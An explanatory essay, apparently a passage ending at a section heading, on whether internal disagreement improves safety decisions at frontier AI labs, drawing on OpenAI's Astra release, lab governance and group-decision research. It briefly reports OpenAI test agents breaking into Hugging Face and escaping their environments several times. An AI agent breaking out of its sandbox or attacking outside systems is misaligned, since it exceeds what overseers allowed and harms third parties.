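# Does internal disagreement inside a frontier AI lab make its safety decisions better?

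## Who decides what is safe enough inside an AI lab, and what would count as a better decision?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People at these companies regularly make safety decisions, which are choices to train, use internally, release, restrict or delay a model in view of the harm it could do. Each company also publishes a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. The rules leave a lot to judgement, and the staff who apply them often disagree. Some of their dissent (open disagreement with the view that a group or its leaders favour) has ended in resignations, dismissals and leaks, and some has probably changed a decision without anyone outside hearing of it. To tell whether dissent improves safety decisions, we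 need to know who makes them and what "better" would mean.

### The case of Astra

OpenAI had not finished testing its new model, Astra, in early August 2026, but the results so far were alarmingly good. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of skill in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while it continued testing.

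Weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to harden its training systems. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and that the company judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

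Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud of the August slowdown and wrote in a post that the company was "erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that defenders should be able to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. OpenAI also had a financial reason to release, since it is counting on income from defensive cybersecurity and its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, has made selling it a priority (Fortune, 2026).

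David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, Robinson wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one release to the next without taking the time that proper caution requires (summarised in The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

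### Who advises and who can block

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, conducts the first formal review. It reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it last revised its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group can advise against a deployment but cannot stop it.

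The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee formed in May 2024, sits above leadership and oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could hold back a release over safety concerns. No other body above management has that power. The committee's members presumably learn most of what they know about a model from the managers whose decision they are reviewing.

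The directors also have an unusual legal duty. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This rule does not apply to a manager who is preparing a launch and worried about the quarter's sales.

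The source of the advisory group's evidence changed over the summer of 2026, but accounts of the change differ. In July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in a statement, which Constantin (2026) printed above the original article in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides accept that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Constantin worried that no single team sees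 all the risks together any more, though Jain does if OpenAI's account is right.

Anthropic follows a different process, set out in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in force since July. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The board hears afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which Anthropic designed to eventually elect a majority of the board.

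The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, so on paper the officer's refusal should block such a decision, a power OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the policy doesn't say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, which is when the power would matter.

The board and the Trust gain a veto in one situation, when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose it. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, gives a lower threshold and says approval is needed when a decision rests partly on such reasoning. The difference between "partly" and "a major role" leaves room for dispute over when approval is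 required. Anthropic's policy leaves judgement calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the officer presumably decides first whether the board and the Trust can veto the officer's own decision.

The rules also change. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Before the first of these, it had promised safeguards that would reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now commits to its own plans and recommends the stricter standard for the whole industry. The July version also reduced the number of employees with enough information to criticize decisions. It requires that at least 200 employees get the complete Risk Report, where previously all staff with regular clearance did. The rest see a lightly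 redacted version.

### What people disagree about

Two colleagues who disagree over a release like Astra's may differ only in their estimates of the risk. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One engineer might see a large improvement, while another might focus on the roughly one attempt in twelve that gets past the model and doubt that the monitoring behind it will catch those attempts. More testing could bring their estimates closer.

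It would not help people who differ in their values, who can agree on every probability and still disagree about how many weeks of delay for legitimate defenders are worth a small cut in the chance of a disaster. Robinson's essay is close to an example. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, on the real risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future. Robinson concluded that in that case the practice of releasing models, finding the faults and patching them should end. Robinson left the company that Christiano had joined as a board member, though the two seem to see much the same danger.

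Job incentives also cause disputes. A chief revenue officer has to sell, while a safety reviewer has a reason to object, because an incident after approval will hurt the reviewer's reputation and an unnecessary delay probably won't. Both may sincerely believe what they argue. Putting safety staff and researchers under the same vice-president changes these incentives, but how it changes them depends on what the vice-president rewards.

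Finally, there is personal distrust, the suspicion that a colleague is hiding test results or will take the argument to a newspaper. Once people distrust each other, they judge a warning by who gave it. OpenAI cited broken trust when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

Researchers who study groups use a coarser division, between task conflict and relationship conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work or the decision, and covers estimates and most disputes over values. Relationship conflict is personal friction, dislike or distrust between members. Incentives can contribute to either. A faction is a lasting group inside an organisation that takes the same side in decision after decision, so a member's position on the next model is predictable before anyone has tested it. Real disputes mix these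 elements. Robinson's complaint about a culture of sprinting, for example, concerns values and incentives at least as much as the odds of an accident.

### Misses and false alarms

A lab can err by approving a model that turns out to be dangerous (a miss) or by blocking or delaying a safe one (a false alarm). Suppose a miss causes a loss of M, a false alarm causes a loss of F, and correct decisions cause no loss. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is p × M from releasing it and (1 − p) × F from holding it back, so release is better only when p is below F / (M + F). If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, p must be below one in a thousand. Colleagues can disagree about release because they estimate p differently or because their values lead them to different ratios of M to F.

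Dissent could simply move the bar, so that the lab blocks more models of every kind. Or it could help the lab tell dangerous models from safe ones. Take three invented review panels, each of which judges the same 100 models, 5 of them dangerous:

| Panel | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 of 5 | 10 of 95 |
| Strict | 0 of 5 | 40 of 95 |
| Well informed | 0 of 5 | 10 of 95 |

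The strict panel is better than the lenient one only if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true when a miss means a catastrophe, but it may not be when a miss means an embarrassing chatbot. The well-informed panel is better than the lenient one whatever the ratio, and it has as few misses as the strict panel with a quarter of the false alarms. So dissent improves a lenient panel's decisions if it makes the panel well-informed, but if it makes the panel strict, the decisions improve only when misses are sufficiently worse than false alarms.

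Caution also has drawbacks in practice. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A rule that looks careful can also lead to poor tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, argued that the extra days had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which had just missed its own deadline.

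Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one careful developer pauses while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This could well be true. But every lab can make this argument, and it always favours going ahead, so colleagues who have nothing to gain from the launch need to question it hard.

### Why nobody can simply count the errors

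Because catastrophes are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that a lab is safe. A lab whose releases each carried a one in a thousand chance of disaster would have a 99% chance of a clean record after 12 launches. At ten times that risk, one in a hundred per launch, the chance would still be 89%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per launch is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 launches without a disaster. Smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, happen more often and are therefore more informative, if the same weaknesses cause both small and large failures.

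False alarms are even harder to detect. When a lab shelves a model, nobody learns what it would have done. OpenAI's August pause may have prevented a second break-in or wasted some weeks, and no later event will show which.

Hindsight biases the available evidence in favor of people who gave warnings. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody has warned of almost everything, and after an accident people remember the colleague who predicted it but forget those who predicted accidents that never happened. The slowdown over Astra looks prudent on its own, but it looks late given the escapes that preceded it. Constantin noted that OpenAI's test agents had broken out of their environments at least three times in three weeks. A fair test of a dissenter would need dated predictions with probabilities attached, including the wrong ones, and labs do not publish these.

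Outsiders mostly see the disagreements that end in a resignation, a leak or a lawsuit, because those that colleagues settle quietly leave no public trace. Neither of OpenAI's posts on Astra mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so readers can't tell from them whether its members agreed or whether leadership followed their advice. At Anthropic, internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the board and the Trust, but the commitment to publish covers only the report. Outsiders also don't see an objection that led to another week of testing, or one that a manager talked a junior colleague out of raising. The public record therefore almost certainly makes dissent look more destructive than it is, and it gives no measure of how often people kept silent.

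## Do groups decide better when their members disagree?

Although nobody can count a lab's errors, psychologists can count a group's errors by giving it a problem whose answer they know. Many use the hidden-profile task, in which the experimenter gives each member facts about several options. The experimenter gives some facts to everyone and others to only one person, dividing them so that most members initially prefer an inferior option. The members have to pool what they know to find the best one.

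### How a group misses an answer it already has

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All the judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses that the others don't.

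| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| What each judge knows | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| What the three know together | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All three judges prefer B. If they begin by saying whom they favour, they will discover that they agree, and they may well stop there. Discussing the facts could change their minds, but any of the three can bring up B's strengths, while each of A's hidden strengths comes up only if the one judge who knows about it thinks to mention it.

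OpenAI's leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement could end up in the same position. Suppose all three have read the same reasons to launch a model, but each has also seen two worrying results that the others haven't. Each may think the model is acceptable, even though none of them would if they had seen all six results.

Groups often miss the best decision when their members hold different facts. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu and colleagues pooled 65 hidden-profile studies and found that such groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for choosing the best option, but their groups still found it less often than they would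 have by guessing. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on meetings of children's heart specialists, cites evidence that clinical teams also made significantly more wrong diagnoses when different members held the important facts.

Talking more may not help either. According to The Psychologist, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only one member had.

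### Disagreement among people who are all wrong

Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the task in 1985, suspected that disagreement would help, according to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when all members had all the facts, but only 18% did with a hidden profile. They gave some groups of four information meant to split them into two pairs, each favouring a different wrong option. Only 12% of these groups chose the best option, compared with 24% of the groups whose information all favoured the same wrong option. But the test was weak, because at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences. Two solid blocs may also argue differently from individuals who each have their own view.

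Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They analysed 135 groups of three students, each of which had to choose one of four candidates for a long-haul pilot job. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each member's sheet listed only some of these points, with three good and three bad for C and four good and two bad for each rival, so C looked worse than the others. Members studied their sheets for 25 minutes, wrote down their own choice and then handed everything back. The experimenters then formed the groups based on those choices so they could control who disagreed with whom. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't.

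| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 100% |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two against one, all wrong | 28% |
| Three different choices, all wrong | 25% |
| Two against one, and the one was right | 65% |
| Three different choices, one of them right | 59% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone in the group started out wrong. Of the groups whose members agreed on a wrong candidate, 2 of 28 (7%) switched to C. Of the groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 (26%) chose C. This is the experiment's best-known result, but it is fragile. If one more of the agreeing groups had chosen C, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Picking one of the four candidates at random would have been right 25% of the time, so disagreement only brought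 groups up to the level of chance.

Having one member who was right made a much bigger difference. These groups succeeded in 26 of 42 cases, although the member who favoured C had no more facts than anyone else and could not have proved alone that C was right. However, the experimenters could not randomly assign who favoured C, so the students who favoured it despite having a poor set of facts may have been unusually good judges or unusually stubborn.

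Groups decided equally well whether one member disagreed with two others or all three disagreed with each other. In an earlier experiment, full disagreement helped more. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, asked groups of three to choose between three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups with three different preferences found the best candidate, compared with 5% of those that split two against one and none of those that agreed. The groups with three different preferences had an advantage because one member always preferred the best candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that the best professor was not as far ahead of the others as the best pilot was, so groups had to share more of the facts before the answer became clear. If that is correct, a lone objector helps most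 when the combined evidence strongly favors one option, but the evidence on a new model often doesn't favor one option so clearly.

### Why disagreement helped

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed the groups discussing the pilots and counted the facts each group mentioned. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts. One of these groups mentioned no facts. Its members compared their preferences, saw that they matched, and finished. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes, mentioned 71% of the facts and came back to each one more often. They were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone already knew or that favoured the speaker's own candidate.

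The researchers then tested which of these differences mattered. Once they controlled for how much a group had talked about C, initial disagreement no longer made a significant difference. So disagreement seems to have worked by getting the group to discuss the neglected candidate. This is unsurprising when one member favours C. When the three members disagreed but none of them favoured C, the best explanation for the extra time they spent on C was that they talked more overall. People who have to defend different candidates go through so many facts that they bring up C's strengths along the way.

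Considered alone, the reduction in one-sided repetition explained part of the effect, but it explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for the amount of discussion. They still think a fairer discussion is necessary, because groups in earlier experiments had talked more without deciding better. The researchers controlled who disagreed but not how much anyone talked, so this explanation of the effect is less certain than the success rates.

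None of the four pilots was the cautious choice, so a group could not do well just by being strict. Disagreement helped these groups tell a good option from bad ones, the same ability that separates a well-informed review panel from one that blocks more models indiscriminately. But the experimenters arranged for first impressions to be wrong. Where first impressions are usually right, a dissenter will sometimes talk a group out of a good decision. The experiment can't show how often, because no hidden-profile group began by agreeing on C.

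### Does the critic have to mean it?

When a team agrees, its manager can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. The manager can't assign authentic dissent, because it comes from people who believe their own objections. If the two worked equally well, a lab could appoint a critic for every launch meeting and would not need to tolerate colleagues who really object.

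Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies. In some groups of three, everyone favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group looked for information that supported the option it already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this one-sided search better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people become less sure of themselves when a colleague has looked at the same problem and honestly reached another conclusion.

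This evidence is useful because the participants were working adults and a one-sided search is a realistic danger for a company that wants to launch a product. A team confident that its model is safe will tend to run the tests it expects the model to pass. However, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured what groups looked for, and a group that searches fairly can still make a bad decision.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth went further by keeping the arguments identical and varying only whether they seemed sincere. Nemeth describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. All four favoured a low sum. A program sent the messages they thought came from each other, and in some sessions one of the supposed colleagues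 argued for a high sum. Some participants thought this was the colleague's real opinion, while others thought the experimenter had asked the colleague to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had read the same words from a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

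In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), a sincere dissenter improved the number and quality of the solutions that participants found to a management problem. Devil's advocates using the same script did not significantly improve either, whether their own views were unknown, openly on the majority's side, or openly in line with the case they had been assigned. Suspicion that an advocate secretly agrees with the majority therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Even an advocate who was known to believe the case lost the benefit once the others knew that the experimenter had assigned the role.

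Nemeth's explanation is that there is little point in engaging with someone who is playing a part, because nobody can persuade them, and that role-playing takes no courage. This fits the results, though Nemeth's experiments don't test it directly. If it is true, it is a problem for labs that assign critics. Anthropic, for example, has colleagues criticise a draft Risk Report. The people who wrote the draft know that the critics were asked to find fault, so they may take an objection less seriously than if the same person had raised it unasked.

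But Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and there was no right answer. A person who considers both sides or thinks of more solutions will not necessarily make a better decision. The dissenter was also following a script, whereas a real devil's advocate can answer objections, ask for a missing number and refuse to drop the subject.

### The case for appointing a critic anyway

A good deal of evidence supports using devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in a meta-analysis of conflict in working teams, report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that past research found devil's advocacy better than relying on experts without any organised opposition. They report the same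 for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of such methods over fifty years. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments used mostly students and left out the role of leaders, which is a serious omission for labs because the person who hears an objection there often controls the objector's pay and promotion.

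Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested a devil's advocate on a hidden-profile task, which has a right answer. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal friction. Waddell and colleagues think this friction could make the decision harder to carry out. They recommend the method only for teams already used to criticising each other constructively, and warn that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to find.

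Most of these findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because the studies made different comparisons. Schwenk asked whether an appointed critic is better than none, while Nemeth mainly asked whether a sincere critic is better than an appointed one. Both can be true. The findings conflict only on whether an appointed critic helps at all. Appointed critics do better in studies that score judgments than in Nemeth's, which score thoughts and ideas, and judgments matter more for a safety decision. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that methods using appointed critics also give a discussion more structure, which could account for some of the gain.

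Real and assigned dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing option. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. In some groups all three members initially had the same preference, and in others they did not. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. The tendency to persist fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. Perhaps the official role made it easier for a member with real doubts to keep voicing them after the first round.

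Keeping an investment that has lost money can be the right decision, since it may still recover, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether their groups were being rational. But people at any company that has spent months and a lot of money training a model will recognize the temptation to persist.

In all of these experiments, a colleague takes on the role for one meeting. A standing red team, whose job is to attack plans and systems, has skills, tools and time that such a colleague lacks.

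### When an AI runs the discussion

Two recent experiments gave groups help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Together they offer a clue about the effects of disagreement, though neither was designed to test it.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task in which they chose one of three cities to host a sporting event. Each group had either no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The AI encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons. Groups with the AI shared more information, but neither the human nor the AI facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

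Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found that an AI facilitator improved decisions in an experiment with 138 groups of three, each choosing one of three candidates for a university post. The AI, which did not know which candidate was best, summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% of groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Nearly all participants received a summary and most also saw a devil's advocate message, so it is impossible to tell how much the advocacy contributed.

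Several differences could explain why help improved decisions in one experiment and not in the other. The experiments used different AI models, group sizes and message timing, and their members started with different kinds of information. Alsobay and colleagues gave all five members information that favoured the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues gave each of three members information that pointed to a different candidate, so one member had reason to favour the right one from the beginning. It may be easier to help a group use a disagreement it already has than to talk it out of a shared mistake.

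The groups without AI suggest that disagreement alone is not enough, however. Their members also had reasons to disagree, and one member had information favouring the best candidate, but they did no better than a random pick among three. The similar groups in the pilot experiment succeeded 59% of the time. Those students argued face to face for 28 minutes on average, while Córdova's participants typed online and could stop after five minutes. People with different views still need enough time and a reason to go through the evidence.

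Groups may also need someone to connect their members' perspectives. *Group-level integrative complexity*, by Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, reports a small experiment with 12 groups in each condition. Disagreement increased the range of perspectives that a group distinguished, while going back over the discussion step by step helped the group connect them.

### From a room of strangers to a frontier lab

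In a hidden-profile task, the group already has all the facts it needs. In early August 2026, OpenAI had not finished testing Astra, and discussion could not have supplied the missing results. A dissenter can still help in such a case by insisting on another test, but these experiments don't measure that benefit. Another test also takes weeks, while the students' arguments took about ten minutes.

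The students also knew that there was a right answer and all wanted to find it, so their disagreement was purely task conflict. When colleagues disagree over values, pooling the facts won't resolve their disagreement, but discussion may at least show them what it is about and keep them from running more tests to settle it.

Nobody in the pilot experiment had anything to lose by objecting. The members were equals with no history together, and the reward for a correct decision was a place in a draw for music vouchers. In a company, people often keep dissent to themselves because they fear others' judgment or want to fit in. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say that dissent is worthless if nobody expresses it. Their results therefore show what disagreement can do once people have voiced it. A lab that hires people with a wide range of opinions but punishes them for speaking up should not expect the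 same benefit.

However, a lab's reviewers have some advantages over the students. They are experts, they can look up facts instead of remembering them, and they can return to a problem the next day. These advantages might make disagreement less necessary or more productive, and the experiments don't show which. Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009), in *Dissent as a facilitator*, concluded that researchers still had work to do before they could tell organisations how best to use dissent.

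The most important difference may be how long people work together. A session of the pilot experiment lasted about 100 minutes. Afterwards, the students never had to work with the person who had kept them arguing, or face the same objection from that person at the next decision.

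## When does disagreement harden into factions, and does it slow decisions?

People at a frontier lab have to keep working with the colleague who kept them arguing, sometimes for years. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to study how disagreement affects teams that stay together. They measure task conflict by asking how often team members disagree about the work, and relationship conflict by asking how much friction or anger there is. Then they check whether teams that report more conflict perform better or worse.

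The result is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that teams with more conflict tend to perform better, and a negative one means that they tend to perform worse. At zero, a team's level of conflict doesn't help predict its performance.

### Three counts of the evidence

De Dreu and Weingart combined 30 studies and found that teams with more conflict performed worse, whether the conflict was about relationships or the task. This contradicted the view in management textbooks around 2000 that relationship conflict hurts a team while task conflict mostly helps it. The correlations were modest. For task conflict the correlation was −.23. If both measures follow a bell curve, that means about 57% of teams with above-average task conflict would perform below average, compared with 50% if conflict and performance were unrelated.

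*The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) reports a larger analysis by de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, first published in 2012. Across 116 studies of 8,880 groups, task conflict had no overall relationship with performance. When the researchers analyzed only the older studies, they found much the same pattern as De Dreu and Weingart, so the newer studies account for the change.

Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, then combined 268 samples of teams and again found a small negative correlation. They also looked at process conflict, over how to organise and divide the work, and status conflict, over who ranks above whom.

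| Correlation with team performance | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task conflict | −.23 | −.01 | −.09 |
| Relationship conflict | −.22 | −.16 | −.28 |
| Process conflict | not included | −.15 | −.33 |
| Status conflict | not included | not included | −.38 |

Only 15 samples measured status conflict, so its figure could easily change. But if the pattern holds in frontier labs, quarrels over who runs the tests and who reports to whom may do more damage than quarrels over whether a model is safe. A reorganisation like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 gives people many occasions to quarrel over roles and reporting lines.

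The correlation between task conflict and performance also varies widely around the average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −.48 and .30 in 80% of settings. So teams that argue more about the work do much worse in some settings and better in others.

### Where task conflict has a better record

In all three analyses, task conflict was associated with worse outcomes in studies where it usually occurred alongside relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation with performance of −.35 where the two types were closely connected, and a weaker but still negative −.10 where they were not. De Wit found a small positive result for task conflict after controlling for relationship and process conflict, but warned that the underlying studies varied too much for the result to be reliable.

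Seniority may matter too. De Wit found a correlation between task conflict and performance of −.21 in lower-level teams and .09 in top management teams, though the figure for top teams was compatible with zero. Senior managers may be better at keeping an argument from becoming personal, since task conflict and personal conflict occurred together less often in their teams. This would be encouraging for a lab whose leaders argue about launches, but Yuan and colleagues found no reliable difference between top teams and others.

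It is also unclear whether the effect of task conflict depends on the kind of work. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict was harmless in production teams but was associated with worse results on complex projects and decisions, the opposite of what textbooks taught. De Wit found no such difference. Yuan and colleagues found the worst results in production and service teams, which is closer to the old textbook view, and their finding rests on many more studies.

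The results on decision quality are the most relevant to safety decisions. De Wit found that task conflict had a more favorable relationship with performance when researchers measured decision quality or profits than when they used broad ratings. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict had a correlation of .19 with decision quality and −.21 with general effectiveness. The positive correlation fits the experiments in which disagreement helped groups find the best candidate. However, only eight samples measured decision quality, and their results varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from −.29 to .67. Profits are a poor substitute for decision quality here, because a lab that released a dangerous model and avoided the consequences would count as a success.

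### Does conflict cause failure, or does failure cause conflict?

A failing team has more to argue about. Its members may question the plan (task conflict) and blame each other (relationship conflict). De Dreu and Weingart point out that the studies they combined can't separate this effect from the harm that conflict does. They suspect that failure causes so much conflict that it hides any good the disagreement did. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, they would probably have reported a lot of conflict, but that wouldn't show that the arguments had caused the break-in.

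Measuring conflict first and performance later reduces the problem. Yuan and colleagues estimate a correlation between task conflict and performance of −.03, indistinguishable from zero, in studies that did this, and about −.17 in studies that measured both at once. The difference nearly disappeared once they also accounted for other features of the studies, so it is only weak evidence that failure comes before conflict.

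There is firmer evidence that unhappy teams rate their own performance lower. The correlation between task conflict and performance was about −.26 when team members rated themselves, but about −.08 when the rating came from someone else or from objective results. The wording of the questions also seems to matter. A newer questionnaire that asks about debate and discussion gave more favourable results than the standard one, which asks about conflict and disagreement. People may remember a dispute as a debate if it went well and as a conflict if it went badly.

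*The Myth of Productive Conflict*, an article from UIC Business at Yuan's own university, overstates the evidence when it concludes that all forms of conflict "undermine team outcomes". The correlations show that conflict and poor results often occur together, but not whether a particular team would do better if its members argued less. De Wit adds that the analysis compares whole studies, so it doesn't establish that an individual team with a lot of both task and relationship conflict will perform badly.

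The experiments don't have this weakness, because the psychologists arranged the disagreement themselves, so failure could not have caused it. But only the questionnaires cover teams that stay together. The two kinds of evidence make it likely that disagreement helps a group use what it knows, and that something that happens in real teams over months or years often cancels the benefit.

### How an argument about the work becomes personal

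Suppose an engineer has spent a month building the monitoring for a new model, and a colleague says it will miss too many attacks. The engineer may take this as criticism of their own competence. De Wit gives this reaction as one reason why task conflict makes people dissatisfied. The engineer then looks for a motive and decides that the colleague wants to embarrass the team or block every launch. At the next meeting, the engineer treats the colleague as an opponent and no longer listens for what might be right in the criticism.

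Expecting hostility also makes people think less well. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst in which people who expected to negotiate with a cooperative partner thought more flexibly and solved problems more creatively than people who expected no conflict. Both abilities fell sharply in those who expected a hostile partner. Colleagues who expect a hostile review meeting may therefore be least open-minded when somebody is trying to tell them about a fault.

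Task conflict often turns into relationship conflict, but not always. Across the studies that De Dreu and Weingart combined, the two had an average correlation of .54. In de Wit's collection, the correlation ranged from −.69 in one study to .93 in another, so in some places people argued about the work a good deal and still got on.

Trust explains part of the difference. De Dreu and Weingart report that Tony Simons and Randall Peterson found the two types of conflict closely connected in teams with little trust and only loosely connected in teams with high trust. If the engineer trusts the colleague, the simplest explanation for the criticism is a fault in the monitoring. De Dreu and Weingart conclude that task conflict can have positive effects only where trust and openness are relatively high and people feel safe speaking up.

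Arguments may erode the trust that makes them possible. De Wit found a correlation of −.45 between task conflict and trust across 16 studies, and a slightly stronger one for relationship conflict. Some of this may come from gloomy people answering every question on the same survey negatively. But if low trust makes arguments personal, and personal arguments lower trust, a team could argue productively about its first model and be unable to do so by its fifth. In a preliminary test using studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues found that the negative correlation between relationship conflict and performance grew stronger over time.

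### When every difference falls along the same line

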